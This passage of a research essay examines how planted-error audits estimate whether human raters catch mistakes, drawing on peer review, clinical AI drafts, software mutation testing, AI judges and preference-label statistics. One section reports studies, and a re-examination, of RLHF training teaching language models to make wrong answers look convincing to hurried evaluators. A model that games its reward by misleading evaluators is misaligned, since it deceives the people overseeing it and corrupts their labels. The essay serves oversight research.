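The rater's results are the same in every row, so they can't show which row is right.

Chance adds more uncertainty. A rater who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 39% to 78%, and that range alone puts the number of natural errors between 12 and 23. The 1977 report gives an example with 100 bugs, 20 of them marked, in which a tester finds 25. If five of those 25 are marked, the estimated total is the correct 100, but with six it drops to 83 and with four it rises to 125. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's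 method.

Planting more errors makes the estimate of natural errors more precise. In an exercise from the Simon Fraser University course notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones, which implies about 300 real faults in all. Chance variation in how many planted faults they find gives a range of only about 270 to 345. But planting more errors doesn't show that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find.

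Software engineers have long doubted that planted bugs are as hard to find as natural ones. The 1977 report concedes that equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", because some bugs are easy for anyone to find and others are consistently hard to find. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind estimates based on planted bugs "troubling" and advises against relying heavily on those estimates, though it considers them better than a guess.

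An auditor could try to avoid the problem by having two people separately check the same document, with no planted errors, and treating the errors one of them finds as if they were planted. If the other reader finds most of those, few errors should remain.

This method can badly underestimate the total when some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a document has 100 natural errors, and any reader has a 90% chance of catching each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the 50 hard ones. Two readers will each find about 50 errors, nearly all of them easy, and about 41 will be on both lists. The second reader has therefore found 82% of the first reader's errors, which implies a total of 50 ÷ 0.82, or about 61. Between them the readers have found about 59, so they would conclude that about two errors remained, when the actual number would be about 41.

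The 1977 report describes this bias. When some bugs are inherently harder to find, the second person is in effect searching only among the easier ones, so the estimate is too low. The report also describes the opposite bias. Two people who use different techniques find different bugs, so their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high.

The same example shows why errors that somebody has already caught make a poor test. The second reader catches 82% of the errors the first reader caught but would catch only 50% of the full set.

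### Programmers and peer reviewers

This problem affects the OpenAI study, one of the few to give people both planted and natural errors. Contractors from the same pool wrote critiques of programs with planted bugs and programs with natural ones. Other contractors judged whether each critique had left out any clear and severe problem. The human critiques left out such problems less often when the bugs were natural.

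But McAleese and colleagues used natural bugs that a reviewer had already caught and planted bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, and both choices probably widen the gap. Without this selection, planted bugs could be harder to catch than the full range of natural ones, easier, or about the same. The study also has no figures on whether the contractors who did best on planted bugs did best on natural ones.

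OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT mostly on programs with planted bugs, and compared it with other AI critics on both planted and natural bugs. CriticGPT did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, which suggests that training on planted bugs carried over to some extent. But its advantage over the regular ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without an added search procedure that made its critiques longer, CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural ones.

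So the ranking of two critics could reverse between planted and natural bugs. Differences in scoring may explain part of this, since the test on planted bugs checked for one particular bug, while the test on natural bugs checked whether the critique had missed anything serious. ChatGPT had also had more training overall. Still, the result suggests that human raters who are trained on planted errors, or paid by their audit scores, may become good at finding the mistakes auditors tend to plant and stop looking for others.

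The evidence on human rankings comes mainly from Callaham and colleagues (1998). Over three and a half years, editors at a medical journal rated 4,161 reviews by 395 peer reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5. Of these reviewers, 124 also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws they found was 0.53. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

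With 124 reviewers, the true correlation probably lies between about 0.4 and 0.65. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.53 means that, of two reviewers picked at random, the one who found more flaws in the test manuscript will also have the better marks about two times in three. That is useful to an editor choosing among hundreds of reviewers, but it would be unfair to dismiss one person over a single bad test.

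The underlying relationship may be stronger than 0.53. One manuscript is a noisy test, since a reviewer may be busy that week or know little about the topic. The journal may also have had few very bad reviewers left to compare. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) describes a very similar marking system at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which is probably the same journal and stops using reviewers who regularly get a 1 or a 2.

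The more serious problem is that an editor's mark doesn't measure how many natural errors a reviewer caught. Editors at *Annals* combine six aspects of a review into one mark. They have no list of the errors in a real manuscript, so they can't mark a reviewer down for missing a flaw the editors missed too. A reviewer who writes long, careful reports might please editors and also mention more of the planted flaws, without being any better at finding the natural errors that matter most.

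Even so, a reviewer's score on the test manuscript may predict the quality of their reviews better than their CV does. Callaham and Tercier tried to predict the marks of 2,856 reviews from the training and experience of the 306 people who wrote them, including academic rank, courses in critical appraisal and research grants. Given one good and one poor review, their statistical models would have picked the good one only 52% or 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This isn't strictly comparable with the two in three above, which concerns reviewers' averages rather than single reviews, but the gap is large. Their conclusions didn't change when they repeated the analysis with averages.

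### Why the type of error matters

A recent trial in a children's emergency department shows how an otherwise realistic audit could give the wrong rate. The investigators randomly assigned 153 children to receive either conventional discharge documents or ones that an AI model drafted and a doctor then edited. The final analysis included 58 of the AI drafts, whose errors were natural.

In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), the doctors removed 18 of 22 statements that the model had added without support (82%), but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). For example, a model might write out "MS" as "multiple sclerosis" when the doctor meant "mitral stenosis", a narrowed heart valve.

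The hospital might have concluded that its doctors catch four errors in five if an audit had planted only unsupported statements, or about one in four if it had planted only wrong expansions. Across both types, the doctors fixed 24 of 44 errors, or 55%. The rates are imprecise because there were so few errors, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If we treat each error as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 30 to 79 percentage points.

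Even the 55% depends on which model the hospital uses. If a new model seldom invented anything but was just as bad at abbreviations, so that nine in ten errors were wrong expansions, the same doctors, checking just as carefully, would fix only about 33% of the errors. An auditor can account for this by measuring the detection rate for each type of error and weighting it by how common that type is. The 1977 report includes models that take a similar approach, sorting bugs into categories of difficulty.

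The doctors may have left some of the wrong expansions in because they didn't matter. The investigators rated none of the discrepancies in the final medical records as seriously consequential. The doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, but that doesn't show whether they noticed the errors they left, because a doctor can rewrite a paragraph and still overlook a wrong expansion in it.

Human checking looks more effective in a study of notes transcribed by speech-recognition software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It doesn't define these percentages. If they are the shares of notes with at least one such error, the checkers removed every such error from about 88% of the faulty notes.

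Speech-recognition errors can be conspicuous. In another study that O'Kane and colleagues describe, a patient was instructed to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, and one system transcribed this as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that error, much as a paediatrician might notice a tenfold dose.

Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. They are also the most common error when AI models turn a conversation into a clinical note. O'Kane and colleagues cite studies in which 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted and 1.47% of note sentences contained invented content. An auditor who plants errors only by changing or adding words will therefore leave out the most common natural error. However, 44% of the sentences with invented content could have caused major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.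 An auditor who plants errors strictly in proportion to their frequency may therefore plant few inventions, even though these are more likely to be dangerous.

To weight the error types correctly, the auditor has to know how common each one is. Registers of reported errors may provide this information. In *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues (2024) analysed 19,550 mistakes with prescription medicines. Half involved the wrong strength, 13% the wrong quantity or pack size, and 7% the wrong medicine.

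The register can't show how many errors pharmacists made. In 2020 Finnish pharmacies dispensed 67.1 million prescriptions and reported 2,117 errors, or about 3 per 100,000. If the true rate was one error per thousand prescriptions, pharmacies made about 67,000 errors and the register contains only 3% of them. Reporting was voluntary, and each year between 59% and 68% of the member pharmacies reported at least one error.

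The study by Mäkinen and colleagues also cannot show what share of errors pharmacists catch, because it excluded errors that the pharmacy corrected before the medicine left the counter, which are the pharmacists' most useful catches. Patients noticed half of the remaining errors. The court records of invented citations have the same gaps.

Patients' role in detecting errors probably also skews the mix of error types reported. Someone who has taken the same tablets for years may spot the wrong strength on the box but is less likely to notice that the pharmacy recorded the dosage instructions incorrectly. Errors of that second type made up only 2% of the reports.

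The mix of natural errors also changes over time. In 2019 Finnish pharmacies began scanning a code on each package, and the computer now raises an alert if the package doesn't match the product the pharmacist selected. Reports of the wrong strength fell from 1,814 in 2018 to 926 in 2020. Mäkinen and colleagues think scanning was probably the main reason. An audit that matched the pharmacies' natural errors in 2018 would have contained too many wrong strengths two years later.

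### Software tests, airport X-rays and AI judges

Other fields have more experience with planted errors, though none of them gives direct evidence about doctors or lawyers.

In mutation testing, programmers check how good their automated tests are by making many small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". They count how many of the altered programs, or mutants, fail a test. The method assumes that most real faults differ from correct code by only a small change. It also assumes that tests that expose simple faults will expose complicated ones too, which is called the coupling effect.

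*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more of the real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran.

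This is good evidence that rankings transfer for software tests. But an automatic test applies the same check every time, whereas a doctor may be tired, skip a paragraph or guess that somebody is testing her. The finding about faults planted by hand may be more relevant to audits, since most medical auditors also have people invent the errors.

*Fault-Based Testing* describes a case in which planting a fault led to the discovery of a natural one. The example program converts line endings in text files, and one of the textbook's authors used it regularly and believed it was correct. A test that should have exposed a planted fault did not, because the original program was already giving the same wrong output. Something similar could happen in a medical audit if an auditor planted an error in a passage that was already wrong. The rater might then object to the natural error and get no credit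 for it.

Airport security systems insert images of guns and other threats into X-rays of real luggage, partly to measure how well screeners detect them. Real attacks are far too rare to calculate a detection rate from, so the planted images provide most of the available data. Screeners may catch real weapons at a different rate, but the planted images do resemble real weapons, since they can come from X-rays of actual guns. Gerald Weinberg, who suggested planting bugs in programmers' work in 1970, took the idea from radar stations that showed their operators simulated aircraft. He admitted that nobody could simulate bugs as realistically as aircraft. Faulty arguments in medical texts are also hard to simulate realistically.

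The closest recent analogy is a study of AI judges, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026). Ghafouri took error-free runs by AI agents that look up patients' records and place medical orders, planted 416 faults of eight types in them, and had six AI models judge the results. When they could see the whole run, the judges caught 84% of the faults on average. They caught 99% of the swapped units but only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the record. Six of the eight types had exactly 60 faults each, so the 84% reflects the mix of faults Ghafouri planted, not how often agents make each mistake.

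Ghafouri also tested the automatic grader that came with the tasks. It caught 91% of the planted faults but none of the 38 in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. A stricter checker then found natural faults in 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed. In all nine, the agent had failed to look up the laboratory result it needed for its decision.

An auditor would not have predicted this from the 91% alone, but could have used the results for each type to see where the grader was likely to fail. The stricter checker caught none of the planted wrong codes and only 30% of the swapped units, so there may have been more natural faults that neither program could detect. There are no results for how the AI judges did on those nine natural faults, and Ghafouri leaves natural errors to future work.

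### Natural errors with a known answer

Investigators could test both kinds of transfer directly if they could find natural errors without relying on readers like the ones they were testing. They can find errors in transcribed notes by comparing the text with the recording, and in computer programs by running tests.

McAleese and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times, and used automatic tests to find one solution that worked and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and an AI critic gave them no significant help. ChatGPT had produced the faults itself, and the investigators knew from the tests which solution was wrong even when the contractors couldn't tell.

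This experiment had no planted bugs, but they would be easy to add. Investigators could plant a bug in some working solutions to the same problems, then give the same programmers a mixture of programs with planted bugs, programs with natural bugs and sound programs. The average detection rates would show whether programmers catch planted and natural bugs equally often, and each programmer's two scores would show whether those who catch more planted bugs also catch more natural ones. The programmers would again have to work without running the code. Otherwise they could use the same method that produced the answer key, and the experiment would reveal little about how well people judge a text by reading it.

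Mathematicians could do something similar with proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They would take proofs that an AI model wrote in ordinary mathematical language, translate each step into a precise statement, and have the computer try to prove or disprove it. If the computer disproves a step, the text contains a natural error at a known place, whether or not any reader noticed it.

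Checking the theorem itself wouldn't be enough, because a bad argument can lead to a true conclusion, as in the backwards proof about multiples of 3. A step that the computer can't prove may still be correct, but difficult or missing some detail. Someone would also have to check that the precise version of each step means the same as the original. Once the investigators had a set of disproved steps, they could give the proofs to mathematicians and count how many of the errors the mathematicians missed.

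Computers can't settle most medical questions this way, but an auditor can slip known natural errors into everyday work, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms. For written answers, several experts could spend hours checking a batch of AI drafts against patients' records and reference works. The auditor could then put the natural errors they found into the drafts clinicians normally review.

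The experts would miss some of the hardest errors, so clinicians' scores would still be too high, but the bias could be much smaller than with errors caught by one hurried reader. In the earlier example of a document with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, an ordinary reader catches half of all the errors but would score 82% on those that another ordinary reader had caught. If the experts caught 95% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones, the same reader would score about 59% on the experts' list.

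## What does a missed error do to a preference label, and how large must an audit be?

If a rater catches a third of planted errors, about a third of her preference labels will be wrong when one answer contains such an error and the other is sound. Asking more raters helps only if they miss different errors. An audit of twenty errors is too small to identify the good raters, but several hundred judgements can give a fair estimate of a group's catch rate.

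### From a missed error to a wrong label

Suppose a rater compares two answers about the feverish toddler, one recommending 180 milligrams of acetaminophen and the other 1,800. The answers are otherwise identical. Let p be the probability that she catches the error, in which case she prefers the sound answer. Let q be the probability that she prefers the faulty answer if she misses the error. The label is then wrong with probability

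(1 − p)q

Peer reviewers caught roughly a third of the major errors planted in papers. If raters catch errors at the same rate, p = 0.33. If the answers look equally good to a rater who misses the error, she picks one at random, so q = 0.5 and the label is wrong 0.67 × 0.5 = 34% of the time. With q = 0.6, it is wrong 40% of the time. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. At that rate, 28% of labels would be wrong with q = 0.5.

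q exceeds one half only if the faulty answer looks better to a rater who misses the fault. It may be longer, sound more assertive, or agree with what the rater already believes. A model that invents a precise dose may seem more helpful than one that asks for the child's weight first.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a rater notices the wrong dose but still prefers that answer because the rest of it is better. If this happened with one catch in ten, the 34% would rise to 37%. But most published detection rates come from people who read one text at a time. Someone who sees 180 and 1,800 side by side may realise that one must be wrong, which probably raises p. Seeing both answers helps less with ordinary pairs, which differ in many ways.

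The 34% also applies only to pairs with one faulty answer. If one pair in ten is like this, missed errors spoil about 3.4% of all labels.

### Asking three raters

Developers can ask three people to label each pair and take the majority's choice. If each rater's label is wrong with probability e, and the raters err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, which is 26% for e = 0.335.

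Raters may instead all miss the same errors. In the extreme case, everyone catches one third of the errors and nobody catches the rest.

| Wrong labels | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, q = 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 0% |
| Independent misses, q = 0.6 | 40% | 35% | 0% |
| Shared misses, q = 0.5 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Shared misses, q = 0.6 | 40% | 43% | 67% |

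With shared misses and q = 0.5, the raters guess at random on two thirds of the pairs, and on those pairs a majority vote is no more accurate than a single rater. With q = 0.6, adding raters makes the labels worse, because a majority picks the better-looking answer more reliably than one rater does. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as raters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

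Real raters fall between these extremes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had members of the public check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about 5.5 raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had made their errors independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall, but the raters must also have found many of the same sentences difficult.

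Replacing the extra people with AI models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A mixture of people and models looks more promising. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of an AI model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models.

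### What the reward model learns

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of preference labels after reversing some of them. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores a small model gave to the better and worse answers. Halving the gap in a model 23 times larger required reversing about 33%. The usual accuracy check showed little of the damage when few labels were reversed. With 10% reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

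It also mattered which labels were wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest difference in quality or the closest pairs. The small model's verdicts differed from those of a model trained on the original labels on 23% of test pairs when the clearest pairs were reversed, and on 40% when the closest pairs were. Labels made wrong by missed errors may be more like the reversed closest pairs, since the two answers look similar to a rater who misses the error.

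An average error rate can hide a type of error that raters always miss. If raters catch every wrong dose but never catch a wrong drug interaction, the reward model will learn about doses but not about interactions. If the raters also slightly prefer answers with wrong interactions, most labels on those pairs will be wrong, and training will make the chatbot more likely to repeat the error.

### Does training on approval make errors harder to see?

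Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on people's preferences, to teach two small models, now long outdated, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators judged the models' answers from before and after this training, with three minutes per question and ten per program. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved.

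| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

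In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the stories. In the terms used above, its p was close to zero, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the apparent gaming of the reward model disappeared.

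The critics reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect on programs. Wen's team replies in that version that it withheld the story deliberately, because busy raters can't check long documents either.

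That is a reasonable description of some raters, but it makes the result much narrower. The experiment shows that training can make errors harder to see when the reward barely depends on whether an answer is true, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern: preference training raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of empty and misleading language, though neither of these measures missed errors.

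### Help from AI critics

Older work tried to raise p. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers at OpenAI to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers then looked for problems, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques written by an AI model. With q = 0.5, that improvement would reduce wrong labels from about 37% to about 28%.

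Two years later, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

More recent studies have found that the form of help matters. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on sentences their AI fact-checker was unsure about. Showing people only the search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people less accurate where the verdict was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer had a detectable benefit, and the full output with the AI's confidence lowered their accuracy.

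In a 2026 study of 416 raters, Shi and colleagues found a similar problem on questions that an AI model got wrong. Unaided committees of three people were right about 37% of the time, while committees that saw a shortlist of the model's answers were right only 21%. The researchers did not treat this comparison as proof of cause and effect, but it suggests that assistance can lead raters who would have made different mistakes to make the same one, and pooling their answers fails when they share mistakes.

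### How many errors does an audit need?

A rater who catches 10 of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. The next table shows how the interval narrows as the audit grows and what it implies for labels if q = 0.5.

| Planted errors, half of them caught | Interval for p | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 15% to 35% |
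| 100 | 40% to 60% | 20% to 30% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 23% to 27% |

Twenty errors per rater are not enough to rank individuals. Suppose one rater truly catches 60% of errors and another catches 50%. In an audit of that size, the worse rater will score higher about one time in five, and they will tie about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need nearly 400 errors per rater.

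Few auditors could run an audit that large. At fifty minutes per program, one reviewer would need about 670 hours to read 400 faulty programs and 400 sound ones. If the auditor kept errors rare, at 5% of programs, the reviewer would have to read 8,000 programs.

Spreading the work over many raters makes a group estimate practical, but it doesn't make every judgement independent. Wu also tested whether people notice when a page shows them the answer they rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of 200 swaps, with a published interval of 86% to 94%. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because 50 people each supplied four trials. Similarly, if 20 raters all judge the same 20 errors, the audit has 400 judgements but only 20 errors, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot.

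### Estimating, weighting and excluding

The least demanding use of an audit is to estimate how many of a group's labels are wrong. The auditor needs a varied set of planted errors, weighted by how common each type is among natural errors, and the average detection rate has to hold for natural errors too. Individual raters don't need precise scores. The auditor can also avoid estimating p and q separately by putting pairs of answers, one sound and one faulty, into the normal labelling work and counting how often raters prefer the faulty one.

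Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for an audit, because people who miss the same error may agree on the wrong answer. Disagreement doesn't reveal who is right either. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowdworkers on 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, and the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These disagreements didn't change a ranking of six AI models, because they largely cancelled out. They may not cancel out in a reward model, because it learns from individual labels.

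Weighting raters requires a good estimate of each rater's accuracy. If raters err independently, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater whose labels are right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.4, about the same as the combined weight of two raters who are right 67% of the time. But for the rater who caught 10 of 20 errors, the interval for the best weight runs from 0.6 to 1.7. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) notes that estimated weights usually work well but come with no guarantee.

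Weighting raters' votes may also improve accuracy only slightly. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) had five raters label each item. A plain majority was right 87.3% of the time and a weighted one 88.1%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of everyone's answers, reached 94.4%. However, it assumes that raters err independently, so its estimates can be wrong when raters miss the same errors. *JABER* (2026) describes a method designed to estimate shared biases too.

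Excluding raters has the most serious consequences for the people involved. Labelling projects have long used hidden test questions to decide whom to exclude. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each person's judgements were tests, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%. That rule may be fair when the questions are easy, but it would exclude nearly everyone if the tests were planted errors that experts usually miss.

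A more lenient rule would still make many mistakes in a small audit. If the auditor drops everyone who catches fewer than 10 of 20 errors, a rater with a true detection rate of 60% has a 13% chance of being dropped, and one with a true rate of 40% has a 24% chance of staying. Excluding raters also changes whose opinions the data contain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

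*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) sensibly had a separate team decide whom to exclude, on grounds unrelated to the study's outcome measures. The team removed one person, and restoring that person's reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

### Duties that follow from deception

An audit deceives raters, if only by omission, so the auditor should explain the deception afterwards. Wu gave all 50 participants a written account of the swaps and let them withdraw their data, though none did. In a medical or legal audit, raters should also receive a list of the planted errors with corrections. Otherwise a doctor who accepted a false dose might remember it as correct. Raters can agree beforehand to be tested occasionally without knowing which texts are tests, as the reviewers at the orthopaedic journals did.

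Planted falsehoods also need to stay out of training data. An auditor who records every planted error, as McAleese and colleagues did, can remove the faulty texts or correct the labels before training begins. Publishing the material helps other researchers but makes it harder to control. Saunders and colleagues released their misleading summaries with descriptions of the flaws, but anyone who copies only the summaries could end up training a model on them.

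The risk to patients depends on where the auditor plants the error. Evans and colleagues used old mammograms, so no current patient's diagnosis depended on the test cases. But if an auditor plants wrong doses in live drafts to parents, two thirds of those errors might reach the parents. The auditor should use a fictitious patient or have the software hold the message back, and should never leave a planted error in a real medical record.
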